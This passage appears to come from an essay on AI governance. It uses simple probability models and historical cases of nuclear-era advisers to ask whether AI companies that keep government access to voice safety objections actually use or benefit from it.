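A company can also act on its own advice, which was Sacks's point. Fermi and Rabi could not have stopped the hydrogen bomb by refusing to work on it, but OpenAI could halt the rollout of a new model, as it did on 28 September. Such acts make advice more believable because they cost money. Altman also said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 on safety grounds. On Calvert's argument, a warning should carry most weight when it comes from someone whose interests favour saying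 the opposite. Sacks tried to make the companies' warnings less credible by attributing them to fear of lawsuits if somebody used their products in a damaging cyberattack.

If one company slows down alone, its rivals can continue, and American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell. The companies may therefore need the government to approve a joint slowdown, or at least tolerate it.

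### Why waiting always looks better

Suppose a company that disagrees with the government has a 95% chance of keeping its advisory seat in a year when it goes along with policy, and a 60% chance in a year when it objects. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| What the company does for four years | Calculation | Chance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Objects every year | 0.6⁴ | 0.13 of holding the seat |
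| Stays silent | 0.95⁴ | 0.81 of holding the seat |
| Stays silent, with a 10% chance each year of ceasing to disagree | (0.95 × 0.9)⁴ | 0.53 of holding the seat and still disagreeing |

Access is useful only for what the company does with it, so silence is less clearly the better choice than it seems. If the company has one serious objection and waits four years to make it, it has an 81% chance of still having access. Waiting is therefore better only if the objection will then do at least 1/0.81, or 1.23, times as much good, which is growth of about 5% a year. People who build AI expect both the stakes and their own importance to grow much faster than that, so they will nearly always decide to wait.

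A company that stays quiet one year to keep its access will reach the same conclusion the next year, because the access is still worth keeping, the stakes are still rising, and the most important decision still seems to lie ahead. It may therefore never object, even though each year's choice is sensible. The advisers Primack and von Hippel describe, who kept quiet to stay effective, could have reasoned the same way.

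One argument for waiting is that, if Calvert is right, officials pay more attention to an objection from a long-standing ally. That alone might make a late objection worth more than 1.23 early ones.

The argument for waiting weakens if the company may change its mind. With a 10% chance each year that it stops disagreeing, a later objection has to do 1.87 times as much good as one made now, or 17% more for each year of delay. Weisskopf's account of Los Alamos suggests that people don't notice their doubts fading, so they will leave this out of the calculation. A company may also stop disagreeing because it has learned something, which shouldn't count as a loss. The change isn't always permanent, either. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for the public to decide on bounds for the most powerful systems. The company's leaders said little about this to the Trump administration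 in 2025, but discussed limits again in 2026.

Waiting also fails if the government makes the crucial decision before the company speaks. If there is a 15% chance of that each year, the chance that after four years the company still has its seat, still disagrees and still has a decision to object to falls to 28%. Oppenheimer's panel faced this problem in 1952. Laws also take time to write, so a warning that arrives in the same year as the danger is too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

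The result depends heavily on the 0.6 chance that a company that objects keeps its seat each year. If that chance is above 0.855 (0.95 × 0.9), four years of open objection are more likely than four years of silence to leave a dissenter in the seat. Amodei's treatment since September is consistent with a chance that high, but twelve weeks is too short to tell, because even at 0.6 a year a company would have an 89% chance of lasting that long.

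Having several patrons also improves the odds. If three offices each had a 0.6 chance per year of keeping an adviser who objects, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would still be listening after four years would be 0.34, compared with 0.13 for a single office. The offices are not really independent, because a president can order all of them to drop a company at once, though Trump's order against Anthropic did not keep all of them away for long.

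### Is losing the seat so bad?

The calculation is too pessimistic because it gives no value to an objection once the objector has gone. Anthropic's public refusal was probably one reason OpenAI later added wording on domestic surveillance to its own Pentagon agreement, so Anthropic may have gained part of what it wanted through a competitor.

An objection can also gain force when later events support it. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks Congress is unlikely to pass major AI safety legislation before a serious incident. If one happens, legislators will look for existing proposals and for people who gave warning. Someone who objected early will then be better placed than someone who held the objection back for later.

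For this to work, somebody outside the government has to know about the objection. The General Advisory Committee's report on the hydrogen bomb stayed secret for more than twenty years. Even a public record may not be enough. Blackett published his objections and later returned to government, but Britain kept its nuclear weapons.

Outsiders can sometimes influence policy without an official advisory role. State officials and senators defeated the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and independent scientists overturned the official advice on the herbicide 2,4,5-T. In both cases, another institution with the power to act was willing to use it. Opponents of Trump's policy on AI development don't yet have a majority in Congress that could do the same.

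A supporter of building AI can reply that outsiders lack the evidence, because only a developer knows what its unreleased models can do, and an outsider who warns about them is guessing. Sacks gave this argument some support when he told Altman and Amodei, "I don't see what you see in the lab." But developers can share what they know. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If those evaluators can publish their findings, a government could learn much of what developers know from people who don't build AI. The evaluators would still need at least one developer willing to give them access, which is a reason to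 have a safety-focused developer whether or not it is welcome in Washington.

### What is left of the seat-at-the-table argument

AI developers do get a hearing. Kinnard names company heads and politicians at the lunch of 29 September, but no independent safety researcher. Bill Gates, who has not run Microsoft for many years, was still hoping for a chance to talk to Trump about the risks of AI. Someone with a leading model is more likely to get a president's attention on this subject than someone with only a good argument.

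AI developers can keep their access to government after giving unwelcome advice, though the evidence so far comes from one White House over one autumn. They are much less likely to keep access to an office whose orders they refuse. A group that builds AI to gain access should therefore expect to be able to tell the government that it is wrong, but not to stop it from using what the group has built.

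The argument is weakest on whether the government acts on the advice. Amodei has had dinner with the President, but the President's aim has not changed. No developer is known to have persuaded the Trump administration to give up a settled aim on AI. The closest case is the April 2025 restriction on H20 chips, which lasted three months. Developers may have had more effect on means, such as outside reviews. That would have some value, but less than is claimed in the argument, and a group has to weigh it against adding another strong competitor to a race it considers dangerous.

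Access brings even less benefit if the group never uses it. To guard against putting off objections indefinitely, the group can decide in advance what would make it object in public, such as a model crossing a stated capability threshold without adequate safeguards. It can then tell its staff or outside evaluators, who could check whether it kept its word. A group that can't name anything that would make it risk its access has no good answer to the charge that it values access for its own sake.
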